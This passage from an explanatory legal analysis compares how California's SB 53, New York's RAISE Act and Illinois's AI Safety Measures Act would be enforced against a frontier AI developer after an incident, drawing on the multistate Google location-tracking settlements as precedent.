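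A California court's findings, however, could bind the developer in New York. If the California court found that the company knew about the incident on day 0, New York could ask its own court to hold the company to that finding. Since *Bernhard v. Bank of America* (1942), California has let people who weren't parties to a case use findings from it against the losing party, and other states must generally give a California judgment the same effect it has in California. Although winning in California would not spare the developer from defending itself in New York, losing might mean that it starts the New York case with important facts already settled against it.

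### What limits the total punishment

Neither law requires one state to give credit for a penalty paid to the other, but a developer can negotiate for it. Since 2018, US Justice Department policy has been to consider what a company pays other authorities for the same misconduct. An attorney general who wants a quick settlement could do the same. The developer might also offer to settle with both states on the same day, so that neither can treat the other's deal as a minimum for its own.

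If the cases go to judgment, judges can give some weight to the other state's action when they assess severity. A failure to report to New York might seem less serious if California had received a prompt report, since at least one public authority knew about the danger.

A developer could also cite *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a $145 million punitive award partly because Utah's courts had punished an insurer for its conduct in other states. That argument would help if New York based a large consumer-law penalty on customers nationwide. It would help little against two penalties for missed reports, because they could total at most $2 million, which is less than 0.4 per cent of any large frontier developer's annual revenue.

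Each state must also show a link to its own territory. The RAISE Act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. In the example, the engineers in the New York office provide that link. If only the San Francisco office used the model, New York would have a weak case, even if the developer sold other models in New York. The state might argue that a model operates in New York when it breaks into a computer there, but no court has ruled on that argument.

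SB 53 has no equivalent clause, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the California law may therefore apply outside the state. But California courts presume that the state's statutes do not govern conduct elsewhere. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the UCL to unpaid overtime that nonresidents had worked in other states. A Texas developer could cite that decision if it had tested an unreleased model only in Texas.

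A developer's location will seldom determine whether these laws apply to its released models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws reach effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because users in the regulating states can access their models.

### How states share an investigation

Attorneys general usually begin a joint investigation by signing a confidentiality agreement, which lets them exchange documents and legal analysis without losing the right to withhold them from the company. The company may agree that whatever it gives one state can go to the others, so it doesn't have to answer the same subpoena many times.

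In a large group of states, a few offices form an executive committee and one or two lead the negotiations. Other states can join the settlement without having done much of the work. Each state normally settles under its own consumer law, so it can enforce the agreement without asking the others. The states negotiate how to divide the money.

### The Google location-tracking settlements

In the cases over Google's location tracking, for example, New York joined a coalition and California did not. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that Google kept recording people's movements after they had turned off the Location History setting. A separate setting, Web & App Activity, also collected location data and was on by default.

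In November 2022 Google agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million. Oregon and Nebraska led the case, according to Insurance Journal's *Google to Pay About $400 Million to Settle Location-Tracking Lawsuit* (2022).

The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Reaches $391.5 Million Multistate Settlement with Google* (2022) lists New York among the participants, but not California. Oregon, Nebraska and seven other states, including Illinois, come first, followed by the rest in alphabetical order. New York is in the alphabetical group, so it probably joined without helping to lead.

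California had investigated separately for several years and reached similar findings, according to Brasseur (2023). In September 2023, ten months after the 40-state deal, Google agreed to pay California $93 million. Bloomberg Law's *Google Pays $93 Million to Settle California Privacy Accusations* (2023) reports that Attorney General Bonta filed the complaint the same day he announced the settlement.

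| | 40 states, 2022 | California, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $391.5 million | $93 million |
| Legal basis | Each state's consumer-protection law | False Advertising Law and UCL |
| Notices | More information whenever a user turns a location setting on or off | Notice when location tracking is on |
| Explanations | A detailed web page on what location data Google collects and how it uses the data | More disclosure of how Google tracks people and what it does with the data |
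| Other terms | Limits on using and storing some location data, and easier account controls | No false statements about location tracking |

JURIST's *California AG announces $93M settlement with Google* (2023) and Stempel, reporting for Reuters, describe the California terms. These overlap so much with the earlier terms that Google could probably meet many of the requirements in both with the same product changes, though it still had to pay twice.

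New York received more than $20 million, or a little over $1 per resident, according to Long Island Business. California received $93 million, or about $2.40 per resident. Arizona, which had also sued separately and litigated for over two years, received $85 million, or more than $11 per resident, according to Law & Crime.

States that stay in a coalition can also receive more money by helping to run it. North Carolina sat on the executive committee and received $17.6 million, while the Georgia Attorney General's Office announced just over $12.4 million for Georgia, which has slightly more people. The announcements do not show how the money was divided, so other factors may have contributed. A smaller group of five states seems to have split its own $9 million from Google equally, since New Hampshire expected $1.8 million, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Attorney General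 Formella Announces Multistate Settlement with Google*.

These figures give California some reason to act alone again, but three states are too few to show that separate cases usually pay more. Money would matter less in that decision under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because each state has its own penalty cap and would gain little by arguing over a shared total.

### Who would probably lead a frontier AI case

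California would probably lead a case about dangerous testing or a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Several of the largest developers have their headquarters there, and the state is already suing OpenAI. California also probably has only one year to seek penalties under SB 53, two years less than New York has under the RAISE Act, so it would have to act sooner.

New York would have the advantage if a developer failed to make a filing, because DIGIT would have the record and could explain it to James's new AI unit. James has also led other states against an AI company, issuing the coalition's June 2026 subpoena to OpenAI.

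Bonta's separate cases against Google and OpenAI suggest that the two offices would share evidence but file their own lawsuits. If many other states joined, most would have to rely on general consumer law because they have no frontier AI statute. The group might then choose a leader for its consumer-protection work, as the Google coalition may have done with Oregon and Nebraska.

### Illinois as a third enforcer

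Illinois will be able to bring its own case over the same incident from 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as the California and New York laws. Only the Illinois attorney general can seek the act's main penalties, which have the same caps as New York's.

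In the example, the developer would also owe Illinois a report on day 3, and missing all three states' reports would raise the maximum penalty to $3 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the 72 hours only when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which avoids the dispute over New York's "or". The developer must send the report to both the state's emergency-management agency and its attorney general, whereas the attorneys general of California and New York may have to wait for another office to share one. Penalties will go into one of the Illinois attorney general's funds, which gives the office a small financial reason to enforce the act.

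Illinois's annual independent audit could be even more useful to California and New York. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an auditor to check whether they have followed the Illinois act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviation. Developers will probably use one framework for all three states, so a skipped test found in the Illinois audit may also be a breach in California and New York.

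Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the Illinois authorities, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The developer must keep the full report for the life of the model plus five years, so New York or California could subpoena the redacted passages. But an annual audit may come too late for California to seek an SB 53 penalty. If the auditor reported in December 2028 on a test the developer had skipped that January, California would have only weeks left to seek one.

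### Whether three laws create three burdens

Developers have some reason to complain about duplication. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Wiley Rein calls the New York law "another unique state standard" and notes its shorter reporting deadline. In Illinois, Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, an industry group, objected that no other state required outside audits, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026).

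Supporters can reply that lawmakers deliberately aligned the texts. New York replaced its original act to bring it closer to California's, and Illinois then used California's as a model. Morrison Foerster finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so one framework and one system card can serve both states.

The Springfield Business Journal reports that Pritzker supports the laws as a national framework that states can build while Congress does not act. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. Their support suggests that at least two of the companies the bill covers thought the extra work was manageable.

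The reply is convincing for most of the paperwork. After an incident, the developer must send one short statement to four offices. It must still register separately in New York every two years and in Illinois every year, and pay part of the administrative costs in both. The Illinois audit is a substantial new expense, but a developer that hires a competent auditor for it does not need another for California or New York.

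Alignment between the states' laws helps less once a developer is accused of a breach. Three attorneys general can interpret the same framework differently, demand different records and ask for conflicting changes. New York also requires more detail than California, so a passage that satisfies a California judge could fail in New York. A developer can avoid that problem by writing one detailed framework for all three states, but it would then have to keep every extra promise in all three.
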